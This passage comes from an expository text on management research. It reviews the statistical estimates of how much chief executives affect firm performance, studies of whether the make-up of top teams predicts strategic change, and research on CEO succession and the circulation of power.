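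Crossland and Hambrick's 2007 results for the United States are typical of later work. They attributed 3.6 percent of the variation in return on assets to the year, 11.8 percent to the industry, 19.1 percent to the firm and 13.4 percent to the chief executive. These add up to 47.9 percent, leaving 52.1 percent unexplained. (Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, mistakenly give 47.9 percent as the unexplained share.) Using a different statistical method on the same firms, Crossland and Hambrick estimated the CEO effect at 30.4 percent.

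### Results, power and goals

The CEO effect measures how much firm performance differs from one chief executive to another, not how much power the job carries. If all chief executives were equally able and wanted the same things, the effect would be zero even if each had complete control of the firm.

The CEO effect is also a poor guide to whose goals a firm pursues. If Ali and Berg both wanted the highest possible profit but Berg was worse at choosing products, there would be a CEO effect without any difference in goals. Conversely, a new CEO might give up some profit to pay higher wages just as demand picks up. If the return on assets stayed the same, the CEO effect would be zero even though the firm's goals had changed.

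The calculation also doesn't show that an executive caused the results. Firm B's average return rose from 2 to 6 percent when Diaz replaced Cruz, but Diaz may have accepted the job because a promising product was about to go on sale. Researchers need other designs to rule this out, such as studies of what happens after a leader's unexpected death.

### Which indicators go in first

If we enter the executives' indicators first in the example, they explain 93 percent of the variation, and adding the firms' indicators explains no more. Anyone who knows that Ali is in charge also knows which firm it is, so the executives' averages already include the difference between the firms.

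The order of entry matters nearly as much in real data. Quigley and Graffin studied 20,348 firm-years (one firm observed for one year) at large American companies from 1993 to 2012. When they entered chief executives last, industry explained 9.3 percent of the variation in return on assets, the firm 25.8 percent and the chief executive 18.0 percent. When they entered chief executives first, the chief executive explained 52.8 percent, almost exactly the sum of those three figures. We therefore can't tell from this calculation whether a lasting advantage belongs to a firm or to the people who have run it. Most researchers enter chief executives last because the firm and its industry were there before them.

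Hambrick and Quigley think the usual method, which compares a firm's return under a chief executive with the firm's average over the whole period, gives chief executives too little credit. In their example, a firm earns 4 percent for five years, 8 percent for ten years under a new chief executive, and 4 percent for another five years under her successor. She raised the return by four points, but the firm's average over the twenty years is 6 percent, so she seems to have added only two, because her own decade makes up half of the average. If her successor had kept the return at 8 percent, the average would have been 7 percent and she would seem to have added only one point. Under this method, Louis Gerstner, whom many people credit with saving IBM, comes out as a poor chief executive.

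Hambrick and Quigley compared executives with the conditions they inherited, measured by the firm's profitability in the two years before each executive started and investors' valuation of the firm at that time relative to its industry. They also measured industry conditions each year, excluding the firm itself. In their sample of 315 firms, using these measures raised the estimated CEO effect from 16.3 to 38.5 percent and lowered the firm effect from 29.8 to 12.1 percent.

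This method has the opposite weakness, because it credits the executive with any inherited advantage that the two measures miss. For instance, if investors had undervalued a firm's patent, the method would credit the next chief executive with the profits from it. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis on 33,996 firm-years in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited* and still attributed about a third of the variation to the chief executive after correcting for the number of variables. The effect tended to be smaller in larger firms and where chief executives had served longer. This is what we would expect if luck inflates the estimate, since good and bad luck have more time to even out over a long tenure.

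### A CEO effect in random numbers

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, tested how large a CEO effect variance decomposition would find where none existed. He kept the real record of who ran which firm and when, but replaced the firms' returns with random numbers. Over 100 trials, the CEO effect averaged 13.3 percent of the variance in returns, compared with 17.7 percent in the real data. From the 17.7 percent he subtracted 13.8 percent, the top of the range that the trials usually produced, and concluded that only 3.9 percent clearly exceeded chance.

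The size of the effect in random data depends on how many averages the regression adds for executives, relative to the number of firm-years. An average fitted to random numbers always picks up some noise, since an executive's five years will by luck come out above or below the firm's usual level. Each additional average absorbs about one firm-year's worth of random variation. Quigley and Graffin's sample has 3,627 chief executives and 1,399 firms. Once the regression has a firm's own average, it adds only two more for a firm with three executives, so the executives add 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 averages in total. Dividing this by the sample's 20,348 firm-years gives about 11 percent. The same calculation works for all four sets of indicators.

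| Indicators | Averages added | Share of 20,348 firm-years | Effect in Quigley and Graffin's random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 19 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Industry | 212 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Firm | 1,186 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| CEO | 2,228 | 10.9% | 11.0% |

Fitza's figure was higher mainly because his sample included executives who appeared for only one year. When Quigley and Graffin added such executives to their own sample, the effect in random data rose to about 13 percent.

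Fitza was right that the usual method inflates the CEO effect, but his subtraction removes too much. Chance produces an effect of 11 percent only if all the variation is random. Only about half of the variation in the real data seems to be random, so chance should contribute about half of that, or 6 points, leaving 12 of the 18 points in Quigley and Graffin's sample. The error is even clearer with the two appliance makers, where random returns would give the four executives an average effect of 29 percent, the same as in the table, so Fitza's subtraction would leave nothing. But each executive's returns stay within one point of that executive's average, and fluctuations that small would account for only about 4 of the 29 points.

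Quigley and Graffin corrected for chance with adjusted R², a standard measure that penalizes a regression for each added variable. The CEO effect was then 13.0 percent in the real data and 0.0 percent in the random data. They also used a multilevel model, which treats CEOs' effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution beyond what yearly fluctuations would produce. With this model, the CEO effect was 21.8 percent in the real data and 0.1 percent in the random data. Both results are a good answer to Fitza's original calculation.

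### Luck that lasts for years

In his rejoinder, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) pointed out that his earlier random numbers had been independent of each other, so a firm that was lucky one year was no more likely to be lucky the next. Under more realistic assumptions, he found the CEO effect almost indistinguishable from chance whichever method he used.

Luck often lasts: a chief executive may inherit a product that sells for years, or a lawsuit over something a predecessor did. Quigley and Graffin themselves mention Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she became head of General Motors.

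Suppose luck has a variance of s² in any one year. If each year's luck is independent, the average over a five-year term has a variance of 0.20s². If 70 percent of each year's luck carries over into the next, the average has a variance of 0.62s², about three times as large. In a multilevel model that assumes independent years, much of the extra variance will be included in the estimated CEO effect.

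Quigley and Graffin acknowledged that they had not accounted for this kind of luck. They expected it to cancel out over a large number of executives, because it can hide a real difference as easily as create a false one. But even if luck cancels out of the average, it still adds to the variance. Suppose half of all chief executives add 2 points to their firm's return and half subtract 2, and that luck, independently of ability, is equally likely to add or subtract another 2. A quarter of them will appear to add 4 points, a quarter will appear to subtract 4, and half will appear to make no difference. The variance is 8, twice what executives' ability alone would produce.

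Fitza's rejoinder is therefore right about the direction of the error. The size of the error is harder to know, because executives' own decisions can also have lasting results. If a chief executive approves a product that sells well for five years, a model that treats all persistence in profits as luck will wrongly count the resulting profits as luck.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, avoided guessing how long luck lasts. They kept each organization's real results but shuffled the order of its leaders, keeping each leader's term intact. If one leader served for two years and the next for one, the shuffled version might put the one-year term first. Lasting luck should inflate the leaders' apparent effect equally in the real and shuffled records, but if leaders matter, changes in performance should match the real terms better than the shuffled ones.

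Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives influence their firms' performance. Their test can detect leaders' effects, since it did so for sports coaches and for national leaders, particularly those of non-democracies. But it may be less suited to companies, because Berry and Fowler assumed that leaders affect results only while in office. They could therefore miss the effect of a chief executive whose new factory takes years to become profitable. Their result makes it unsafe to read 21.8 percent as chief executives' own contribution, but it doesn't show that the contribution is zero.

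A similar problem affects research on what firms do, which is closer to the question of goals than research on their profits. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed top managers who moved between companies and found that individual managers mattered for a wide range of investment, financial and organizational decisions. *Revisiting managerial "style"* (Jarosiewicz and Ross, 2023) tried to replicate this and mostly got weaker results. It then randomly assigned managers in the data to firms where they had never worked, and found manager effects generally as strong as those estimated from their real jobs. Managers may still have distinctive styles, but following them between companies in this way gives little evidence of it.

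### The rise since 1950

*Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) covers 1,015 American firms over 60 years. The CEO effect rose from each 20-year period to the next on all three measures of performance, with both the usual method and a multilevel model. The table shows how the usual method divided the variation in return on assets.

| Source | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
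|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 5.4% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Industry | 16.1% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Firm | 47.9% | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| CEO | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Unexplained | 22.9% | 46.4% | 46.7% |

Quigley and Hambrick suggest several reasons why chief executives might have come to matter more. From the late 1970s, investors pressed them to maximize shareholder returns, which required bolder decisions. Competition and technological change sped up, so good and bad judgment had larger consequences. Executives also had more options, such as moving production abroad or forming alliances. These changes might also help explain why the press and boards began to give chief executives so much more attention.

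But firms' results also became much less predictable. The standard deviation of return on assets roughly tripled, from 3.7 to 11.6 percentage points, and the unexplained share doubled. The CEO effect was about a third the size of the unexplained share in both the first and last periods. Chance inflates the CEO effect in proportion to the random variation in the data, so greater volatility alone would produce some of the rise. The multilevel model should remove the part due to luck that is independent from year to year, and it still shows an increase from 13.8 to 22.9 percent. It would not remove the effect of luck that persists across years, which may also have grown.

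### Chief executives and their colleagues

Most of these studies leave out the rest of the top team, so they attribute to the chief executive anything that colleagues achieved during the same years. *The relative importance of CEOS and non-CEOS over firm performance* (Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, 2019) estimated the effects of both, using data on 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers from 2004 to 2017. On average across industry groups, chief executives explained 9.8 percent of the variation in return on assets and the other managers explained 7.4 percent. The gap is only weak evidence of a real difference (p = .08), and in one group of service industries the other managers explained more.

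Bolinger and colleagues then separated managers who had joined the team under the current chief executive from those who were already there. The newer managers explained 5.7 percent of the variation and the earlier ones 1.9 percent. Under chief executives who had served for over six years, the newer managers explained more than they did under those in their first three years, while the effect of the earlier managers fell almost to zero. They conclude that chief executives gain indirect influence by choosing their colleagues.

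That is plausible, but the number of managers in each group could produce much the same pattern. After six years, few of the old managers remain, so as a group they would explain less even if each of them mattered as much as before. The model also has no separate term for the firm. If a strong brand keeps a company profitable for decades, the model will attribute some of the resulting difference in returns to whoever is on the company's top team.

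### Predicting results the model has not seen

Another way to guard against chance is to test a model on data not used to build it. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (Shimao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the CEO effect as the improvement in a model's predictions of firm performance on such data when it has information about the chief executive as well as the firm. The study covered 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years and found no substantive improvement. Its main model used gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision rules, and close to 100 alternative models gave consistent results.

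A variance decomposition can give a large CEO effect even when information about the chief executive adds little to predictions. The decomposition uses an executive's whole term to calculate that executive's average, including the very years it then explains. A forecaster has only the years so far, and they are a noisy guide. Quigley and Graffin's multilevel estimates put the variance between chief executives at 13.7 and the yearly unexplained variance at 32.0. If those figures are right and the firm's usual level is known, the share of the differences between executives that a forecaster can predict after n years is

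13.7n / (13.7n + 32.0).

This share is 30 percent after one year and 68 percent after five. A true CEO effect of 21.8 percent would therefore improve predictions by about 6 or 7 percentage points after one year and 15 after five. These gains are large enough that the difficulty of learning about individual executives can't fully explain Shimao and colleagues' result.

The information about the firm may already reflect what the executive has done. Suppose a new chief executive raises a firm's return from 4 to 8 percent and keeps it there. A model based on last year's return will then predict 8 percent, so adding the executive's name won't improve the prediction, even though she caused the whole increase. Conversely, if healthy firms tend to hire graduates of one business school, a chief executive's degree will help predict profits even if those graduates have no effect on them.

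How well performance can be predicted also depends on the kind of information used. *Contextualized CEO Effect* reports that text about chief executives' careers and their firms' circumstances improved predictions of performance by 3.54 percentage points on new data. Some of that gain may come from the descriptions of the firms rather than of the executives. The improvement was larger in heavily regulated industries, which is surprising if regulation leaves executives less room to act. The study suggests that chief executives matter in those industries because they manage risk.

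The CEO's apparent influence may also depend on how far ahead performance is measured. *Replication Study of “The Use of Variance Decomposition”* applied machine learning to data from 1999 to 2024 and found that the firm's finances dominated short-term predictions, while the influence of CEO characteristics grew until the third year. Those characteristics included pay, which may reflect how well the firm was already doing. Quigley and Graffin, by contrast, found that the CEO effect rose slightly when they matched CEOs with results one year later, but fell substantially at two and three years.

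## Whether the make-up of top teams predicts strategic change

Tests of upper echelons theory look at particular traits of executives, often those of the whole top team, whereas estimates of the CEO effect do not show which of a chief executive's traits matter. Many of these tests examine whether the traits predict strategic change, such as a move into new lines of business.

### Why mixed teams might change more, or less

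Suppose the appliance maker's five top executives are all engineers who rose through the factory. When sales fall, they can probably agree on a response within a week, but every response they think of may involve the machines. A team of two engineers, two accountants and a marketer would think of more responses but have more trouble choosing one.

*Top Management Team Diversity* (Homberg and Bui, 2013) traces these two expectations to different lines of research in social psychology. On the information and decision-making view, people with different backgrounds make better decisions because they bring more information and broader perspectives. On the similarity-attraction view, people feel uncertain around colleagues unlike them, while similar people identify with their team more readily and hold together better, which helps them decide well. Both views have some support. Studies have linked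 mixed functional backgrounds in top teams to more administrative innovation, but also to less information sharing and less effective communication.

A firm changes its strategy only if its executives both think of an alternative and agree to adopt it. If a team of engineers sees a better strategy in 50 percent of cases and agrees to adopt it in 80 percent of those, it will change strategy in 40 percent of cases. A mixed team that sees a better strategy in 80 percent of cases but agrees to adopt it in only 50 percent of those will change strategy just as often. A researcher who compared the two teams would find no link between heterogeneity and change, even though heterogeneity made the team more likely to see a better strategy and less likely to agree on it.

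### Measuring heterogeneity

For traits that come in categories, such as functional background, the usual measure is the Blau index,

B = 1 − (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_k²),

where each p is the share of the team in one category. The team with two engineers, two accountants and a marketer has shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so its index is 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.64. This is the chance that two random picks from the team, with the first person eligible again for the second pick, come from different categories.

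| Five-person team | Blau index |
|---|---|
| Five engineers | 0 |
| Four engineers, one marketer | 0.32 |
| Four marketers, one engineer | 0.32 |
| Two engineers, two accountants, one marketer | 0.64 |
| Five people from five different functions | 0.80 |

For numerical traits such as age and tenure, researchers often use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It can fall even when the gaps between people stay the same. Three executives with one, two and three years of service score 0.41, but ten years later, with 11, 12 and 13 years, they score 0.07.

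Both measures count every executive equally, whatever their power. The Blau index also ignores which categories the members belong to, so four engineers and a marketer get the same score as four marketers and an engineer. Yet we would expect the first team to favour the appliance maker's new plant and the second to favour the wider product range. Heterogeneity might therefore predict how much a firm changes, but it is of little use for predicting which goals the firm will pursue. Averages such as mean age and tenure, or the share of executives with a particular training, are more useful for predicting those goals.

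### Which large firms changed course

In an influential early study, *Top Management Team Demography and Corporate Strategic Change*, Wiersema and Bantel (1992) used both kinds of measure on a sample of Fortune 500 companies. They treated the top management team as the dominant coalition and measured strategic change by the change in a firm's level of diversification. They controlled for the firm's earlier performance, its size, the size of its top team and the structure of its industry.

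The firms most likely to change had top teams with these traits:

- a lower average age
- shorter service in the company
- longer service together on the team
- more formal education
- more academic training in the sciences
- more varied fields of study.

Most of this fits Hambrick and Mason's predictions about age, education and tenure. The two results on length of service are compatible because one concerns time in the firm and the other concerns time together on the top team. Five executives who all joined from other companies eight years ago have little attachment to the firm's older habits and have had time to learn to work together. Five lifelong employees who reached the top last year are in the opposite position.

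The results also give some support to both views of mixed teams. Firms changed strategy more when their top executives had studied varied fields, as we would expect if variety brings in more options. They also changed more when the executives had served together for longer, which should make it easier to agree. Only one of the six traits, variety in fields of study, measures how much the members differ, so the study is better evidence that executives' backgrounds matter than that mixing backgrounds matters.

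Wiersema and Bantel measured the absolute change in diversification, which ignores whether diversification rose or fell. Suppose the appliance maker earns all its revenue from appliances and then buys a furniture business of equal size, while another company with two equal businesses sells one of them. Both firms get the same score for change, even if the first wanted growth and the second wanted a higher return on capital. An age effect in these data would mean that younger teams are more willing to change their firm's diversification in either direction.

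It is also unclear whether changes in the top team come before or after changes in strategy. Keck and Tushman (1988) found that the variety of functions in top teams rises when a firm reorients its strategy and falls in stable periods.

### How to pool studies, and how small 0.1 is

Researchers combine studies in a meta-analysis because no single sample can settle whether a weak relationship exists. They convert each result to a common scale, often a correlation, and average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If three studies of 50, 200 and 250 firms find correlations of .30, .10 and zero, the plain average is .13, but weighting by the number of firms reduces it to .07 because the largest correlation comes from the smallest study. Many meta-analyses also allow the true correlation to differ between settings and estimate how widely it varies.

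By a common convention, a correlation of about .1 is weak, .3 is moderate and .5 is strong. If heterogeneity and strategic change correlate at .1, heterogeneity accounts for 1 percent of the variation in change. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 53 percent of firms with above-average heterogeneity would also be above average in change, compared with 47 percent of firms with below-average heterogeneity. That difference might matter to an investor with stakes in a thousand firms, but it would be nearly useless to a board choosing one executive.

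Weak relationships are also hard to detect. A study needs nearly 800 firms to have an 80 percent chance of finding a true correlation of .1 at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Many studies of top teams are far smaller. Kokot (2026), who describes the results on heterogeneity as inconsistent, studied 62 companies. In a sample of that size, a simple correlation has to reach about .25 to be significant. If the true correlation is .1 and journals publish mainly significant results, most published correlations from samples this small will be at least twice the true size.

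### Heterogeneity and financial performance

In *Top management teams, strategy and financial performance*, Certo, Lester and colleagues (2006) combined 27 studies published between 1992 and 2002. They found "modest support" for direct links between the traits of top teams and financial performance, and signs that the links depended on other conditions.

Homberg and Bui covered the following decade, from 2000 to 2010, and reached a more negative conclusion. Their search found 120 papers, of which 53 met their criteria, and only five of those had been in the earlier meta-analysis. The 53 studies contained 263 estimates of the link between a type of heterogeneity and a measure of performance.

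| Type of heterogeneity | Estimates | Significant and positive | Significant and negative | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional background | 93 | 29 | 20 | 44 |
| Education | 72 | 13 | 8 | 51 |
| Tenure | 76 | 20 | 10 | 46 |
| Gender | 22 | 2 | 0 | 20 |

To separate a real effect from publication bias, the tendency of some results to reach print more easily than others, Homberg and Bui fitted the line

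t = a + b(1/SE).

Here SE is an estimate's standard error, which is small when the estimate is precise, and t is the estimate divided by SE. If heterogeneity has a real effect, precise studies should have larger values of t, so b should differ from zero. If positive results are more likely to be published, t will tend to be positive even in imprecise studies, and a measures this tendency.

Their estimate of a was 0.80, clearly above zero, and their estimate of b was −0.002, indistinguishable from zero. They found the same pattern for financial measures such as return on assets, for measures of decision-making and strategic reorientation, and when they used one randomly chosen estimate from each study. They concluded that there is publication bias in the literature and that heterogeneity has no genuine direct effect on performance.

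Publication bias plausibly explains the surplus of positive results, but a preference for findings that favour mixed teams can't explain why so many results were negative. If heterogeneity never had any effect and researchers reported everything, about 13 of the 263 estimates should have been significant by chance, half of them negative. Instead, 102 were significant, and 38 of those were negative. Either researchers and journals favour significant results in either direction, or heterogeneity helps some firms and harms others.

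The test for a genuine effect may also be weak. Homberg and Bui describe it as using the regression coefficients that studies report, and the standard error of a coefficient depends on its units. A study that measures profit in percentage points will have a standard error 100 times as large as one that measures it as a proportion, even if both are equally precise. Unless Homberg and Bui first put the standard errors on a common scale, differences in units could have hidden a small effect. They also left out unpublished studies and those in lower-ranked journals, where insignificant results may be more common. Even so, nothing in their data suggests that a mixed top team generally makes a firm much more profitable.

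### Corporate entrepreneurship

Corporate entrepreneurship, which covers innovation, new ventures and strategic renewal within established firms, is closer to what executives decide than performance is. Saeed, Alasadi and colleagues combined 128 effects from 57 samples in *Top management team attributes and corporate entrepreneurship* (2024). Some of their figures are for the chief executive alone.

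| Trait | Average correlation | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|
| Heterogeneity | .06 | −.14 to .38 |
| Team size | .14 | −.19 to .46 |
| Tenure | .01 | −.23 to .18 |
| General education and experience | .04 | −.15 to .30 |
| Entrepreneurial skills and knowledge | .38 | −.15 to .72 |
| Transformational leadership | .33 | −.03 to .67 |

Top-team traits that researchers can look up in an annual report are weakly related to entrepreneurship or not related at all. Heterogeneity accounts for less than half of 1 percent of the variation. Team size has a slightly stronger link, which remained after controlling for firm size. The average correlation for tenure is practically zero, but this figure combines service in the company with service on the team. Wiersema and Bantel had found that these two kinds of tenure have opposite effects, so two real effects could have cancelled out.

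Entrepreneurial skills and inspiring leadership have much stronger links. This supports the critics who doubted that age and tenure were good stand-ins for what executives know and value. But some of these measures come close to restating the outcome. For example, entrepreneurial skill includes how alert managers are to new opportunities, and managers at a firm that has just launched new ventures are likely to describe themselves as alert. Across all the traits, links were weaker in studies that followed firms over time than in those that surveyed them once, and weaker in leading journals than in others. Both patterns suggest that the averages are too high.

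Saeed and colleagues found that the links were slightly weaker in countries that give managers more freedom, although the theory of managerial discretion implies that they should be stronger. They suggest that executives who must seek consensus draw more of their staff into developing new ideas. Firm size, which they used as a sign of inertia, made no reliable difference to the links overall.

### A failed replication and 118 samples

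Bergh, Orlandi and colleagues (2025), in *The Upper Echelons Perspective 40 Years Later*, re-examined whether top teams' demographic traits predict strategic change. They could not replicate the findings of one of the foundational studies of upper echelons theory, but their meta-analysis of 118 samples, with 33,337 firm-level relationships, confirmed much of the original framework. The links depended on how researchers had measured the team and on the period they had studied.

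The failure is not unusual for the field. Bergh and other colleagues had earlier tried to reproduce published results in strategic management. In almost a third of the studies they could retest, the reported support for hypotheses was no longer statistically significant. Many more results lost significance than gained it.

A meta-analysis can support a theory even when one of its best-known studies fails to replicate, because that study is only one of many. The original result may have been luck, or it may have been true of its time. Large American companies had different owners and faced different competition in the 1980s, and the finding that links vary by period makes the second explanation more believable. But pooling studies does not correct their flaws. If many of the 118 samples were published because their results were significant, the average correlation will be too high. Support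 for the theory also need not mean that executives' traits matter much, because a correlation of only about .01 would be statistically significant in a single sample of 33,337 observations.

The definition of the team can change a study's result. Suppose three engineers make all the appliance maker's major decisions. A researcher who counts only them gets a Blau index of zero. Another researcher counts every officer in the annual report, which adds a lawyer, a personnel chief and a head of communications, and gets an index of 0.67. This turns one of the most uniform teams in the sample into one of the most varied. If the company then keeps its old strategy, it will count in favour of the theory in the first study and against it in the second.

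### Why strategy and profit can give different answers

Strategic change may be easier to predict from a top team's make-up than profit is, because the team affects change more directly. Suppose a team trait correlates .3 with strategic change, change correlates .1 with later profit, and the trait affects profit only through change. The correlation between the trait and profit will then be .3 × .1 = .03, too small for almost any study to detect. Change can also raise profit at some firms and lower it at others. If younger teams make more good acquisitions and more bad ones, their age will predict how many companies they buy but not how much they earn on average.

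This can't be the whole explanation, because Homberg and Bui also found no effect on their measures of decision-making, which included strategic reorientation. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the use of different predictors. Homberg and Bui examined only heterogeneity, while most of the traits that predicted strategic change in Wiersema and Bantel's study were averages, such as mean age. A firm's strategy could depend on how old or well educated its executives are, even if differences among them matter little.

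A small average correlation can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Hambrick and Mason predicted that mixed teams would do better in turbulent conditions and worse in stable ones. If the correlation between heterogeneity and performance were .2 in half of all firms and −.2 in the other half, the average would be zero even though the theory was right about every firm. The correlation between heterogeneity and entrepreneurship does vary in this way. Saeed and colleagues put its average at .08 after correcting for measurement error, and their estimate of its spread implies that the true value is between about −.2 and .36 in most settings. It would be negative in more than a quarter of all settings.

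Those settings are harder to identify in advance. How a team works together may matter. *Top Management Team Diversity and Firm Performance*, a study of 33 information technology firms, found that collaboration, accurate exchange of information and decentralized decisions altered the link between heterogeneity and financial results. Faultlines and interdependence, discussed earlier, could do the same. But with so many possible conditions and such small samples, researchers can usually find some subgroup in which heterogeneity seems to matter, so these results need replication as much as the averages do.

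Averages of the amount of change also leave out its direction. Post, Lokshin and Boone (2022), in *What changes after women enter top management teams?*, found that after women joined the top team, firms relied less on buying knowledge from outside, as in an acquisition, and more on building it themselves. A company that moved $50 million from acquisitions to its own laboratories might show no change in diversification. The Blau index similarly doesn't show whether men or women are the majority, since it is 0.32 both for a team of four men and a woman and for a team of four women and a man.

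## How succession moves power, and the rise of sales and finance executives

Every executive eventually leaves, and each departure gives someone else a chance to change the firm's direction, though researchers who study top teams usually treat a team's membership as given. Some theorists think power becomes entrenched, because people who have it can use it to keep it. Others think it circulates, because rivals and new problems eventually unseat whoever is in charge.

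### Entrenchment and circulation

Suppose the appliance maker's sales chief becomes its chief executive. Like a powerful department, she can use her influence to protect her position, for instance by filling the board with allies. But several executives below her want her job, and the wide product range that suited the market when she took over may suit it less each year. If profits fall, the production chief can tell the directors that the range was a mistake and offer to cut it.

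Ocasio (1994), in *Political Dynamics and the Circulation of Power*, compared the accounts of power as entrenched and as circulating, using successions at American industrial corporations from 1960 to 1990. A chief executive's risk of losing the job should fall with time in office if power becomes entrenched and rise if it circulates. Ocasio found that the risk rose during the first ten years and then slowly declined.

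The rise in chief executives' risk of removal during the first decade is better evidence for circulation than the decline is for entrenchment, because the average risk can fall without anyone becoming more secure. Suppose half of all chief executives face a constant 5 percent risk of removal each year and the other half face a constant 15 percent risk. The average risk is 10 percent at first. After ten years most of the high-risk executives have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is about 7.5 percent. This sorting can only lower the average, so it can't explain the rise.

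Retirement might explain part of the rise, since someone appointed at 55 is close to the usual retirement age ten years later. Ocasio used chief executives' ages to separate dismissals from retirements. Shen and Cannella (2002), in *Revisiting the Performance Consequences of CEO Succession*, thought this method too crude for their own study. Researchers often treat anyone who leaves before 64 as dismissed, but many chief executives in Shen and Cannella's sample gave up the title at 62 or 63 and chaired the board for another year or two. Boards are unlikely to keep someone they have just dismissed as chair, so these were probably retirements. If Ocasio's data include many such cases, contests for power account for less of the rise than he thought.

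In Ocasio's study, hard times led firms to replace their chief executives when combined with a large board and long prior board tenure, but not on their own. Firms in trouble were also more likely to replace the chief executive when more of their own managers sat on the board. This contradicts the usual view that inside directors protect their boss because he controls their careers. In Ocasio's model they are also potential rivals, since they know the firm's problems and some of them could take over. A board seat may therefore make the appliance maker's production chief more of a threat to the chief executive.

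### Insiders who replace a dismissed chief executive

Most researchers had divided new chief executives into insiders and outsiders, and assumed that boards chose insiders for continuity. Shen and Cannella objected that some insiders get the job by challenging the sitting chief executive. They sorted 228 successions at large American companies between 1988 and 1994 into three types.

| Type of successor | How they get the job | Number |
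|---|---|---|
| Follower | Promoted from inside after an ordinary retirement | 159 |
| Contender | Promoted from inside after a dismissal | 41 |
| Outsider | Hired from another organization | 28 |

A follower has often learned the job from the outgoing chief executive and shares that person's views. A contender knows the firm just as well, but the directors want change and no predecessor sits on the board to object. Shen and Cannella therefore expected firms under contenders to earn a higher return on assets over the next three years. After controls, the difference was 0.04 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero.

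Shen and Cannella found that the effect of other senior executives' departures on profitability depended on the type of successor. They had predicted that replacing these executives would help a contender, who knows which colleagues are worth keeping, and harm an outsider, who doesn't. Firms did best when the previous chief executive had served for a moderate time, possibly because very short terms leave a firm in disorder and very long ones leave it with an outdated strategy.

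Shen and Cannella inferred contests from the circumstances of each succession rather than observing them. They counted a successor as a contender if the previous chief executive left both the job and the board before the age of 64 and an officer of the firm took over. But outside directors could have forced the change and then promoted the most suitable officer, who may never have challenged anyone. The chief executives whom contenders replaced had usually served for less time than the others, as we might expect if many contests come in the first decade. However, anyone who leaves before 64 has had less time to build a long tenure, so the definition itself produces some of this difference.

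### Predecessors who stay on the board

A retiring chief executive can also keep some power by becoming chair of the board. Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the Former CEO Stays On as Board Chair*, studied 181 successions at American computer hardware, software and electronics companies between 1994 and 2006. The predecessor chaired the board after 51 percent of these successions, and was still chair a year later in 39 percent of cases. Successors changed their companies less while the predecessor was chair and more afterwards, but the table shows that this was not true of every kind of change.

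| Type of change | While the predecessor is chair | First year without the predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts in spending on advertising, research and overheads | Smaller | Larger |
| Businesses sold | Fewer | More |
| Businesses bought | No clear difference | Fewer |
| Senior executives leaving | Fewer | More |
| Senior executives joining | No clear difference | More |

While the predecessor was chair, shifts in spending were about 24 percent smaller than otherwise expected, and changes in the return on assets were about 29 percent smaller. New chief executives seemed free to buy companies or hire executives but had trouble undoing what they had inherited, such as selling a business the predecessor had bought. Harvey Golub, a former head of American Express, said a successor may avoid changes to spare the old chief executive's feelings.

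Boards that want continuity may keep a predecessor, so the firm's inertia could result from the board's wishes rather than the predecessor's presence. Quigley and Hambrick controlled for earlier performance, forced departures and the choice of an outsider, and used a statistical correction for other reasons a predecessor might stay. They also point out that poor performance did not always end a predecessor's influence, since 15 of the 52 firms whose share returns before the succession were in the bottom third kept the old chief executive as chair for at least a year.

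The results did not differ reliably according to whether the predecessor had founded the firm, owned many shares or served for a long time. Quigley and Hambrick conclude that the position of chair provides enough influence by itself. They also suggest that predecessors prevent big gains more than big losses, but the estimated effects, −0.38 for gains in return on assets and −0.13 for losses, are too imprecise to establish a difference. Later research by Cummings, Eggers and Wang, described in Walton College's *Above Board*, examines how independent directors can make strategic change easier when a former chief executive stays on the board. If they can, a firm need not choose between the predecessor's experience and the successor's ideas.

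### What a new chief executive changes

The broadest evidence on succession comes from *CEO succession, strategic change, and post-succession performance* (Schepker, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which combined 60 samples covering 13,578 successions. Performance tended to fall in the short term after a new chief executive took over, but succession had no direct effect on it in the long term. Chief executives promoted from inside the firm improved long-term performance and changed strategy less than outsiders, whose changes were associated with worse performance later.

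In a summary of the same research, Schepker, Kim and colleagues (2018) add that forced successions were followed by no more strategic change than planned ones. This doesn't fit well with the theory of circulation, because if rivals and directors remove a chief executive to get a new direction, forced departures should lead to larger changes. Many boards may dismiss chief executives for poor results without objecting to their strategy. Or researchers may often be unable to tell a dismissal from a retirement, which would hide a real difference.

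These studies suggest that power can pass from one executive to another without much effect on a firm's goals. If the appliance maker's sales chief retires, picks her deputy as successor and chairs the board, the firm will have a new chief executive but probably the same wide range of products. An outsider is more likely to change the strategy, but boards often hire outsiders when the firm already needs to change, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the outsider caused.

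### From manufacturing to sales to finance

Over several decades, many separate successions can change what kind of person runs large companies. The sociologist Neil Fligstein studied the heads of the 100 largest American corporations from 1919 to 1979 in a 1987 article and his book *The Transformation of Corporate Control* (1990). In the early decades, founders or manufacturing executives typically ran these companies. Sales and marketing executives came to dominate in the middle of the century, and finance executives then gradually replaced them.

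Fligstein linked each group to what he called a conception of control, a shared understanding among managers and owners of how a large company makes money.

| Group in charge | View of the company | Typical strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | A producer that needs steady output and stable prices | Control supplies and production, and buy similar firms |
| Sales and marketing | A seller that must find and keep customers | Advertise, widen the range and enter new markets |
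| Finance | A collection of investments | Buy and sell businesses, often in unrelated industries |

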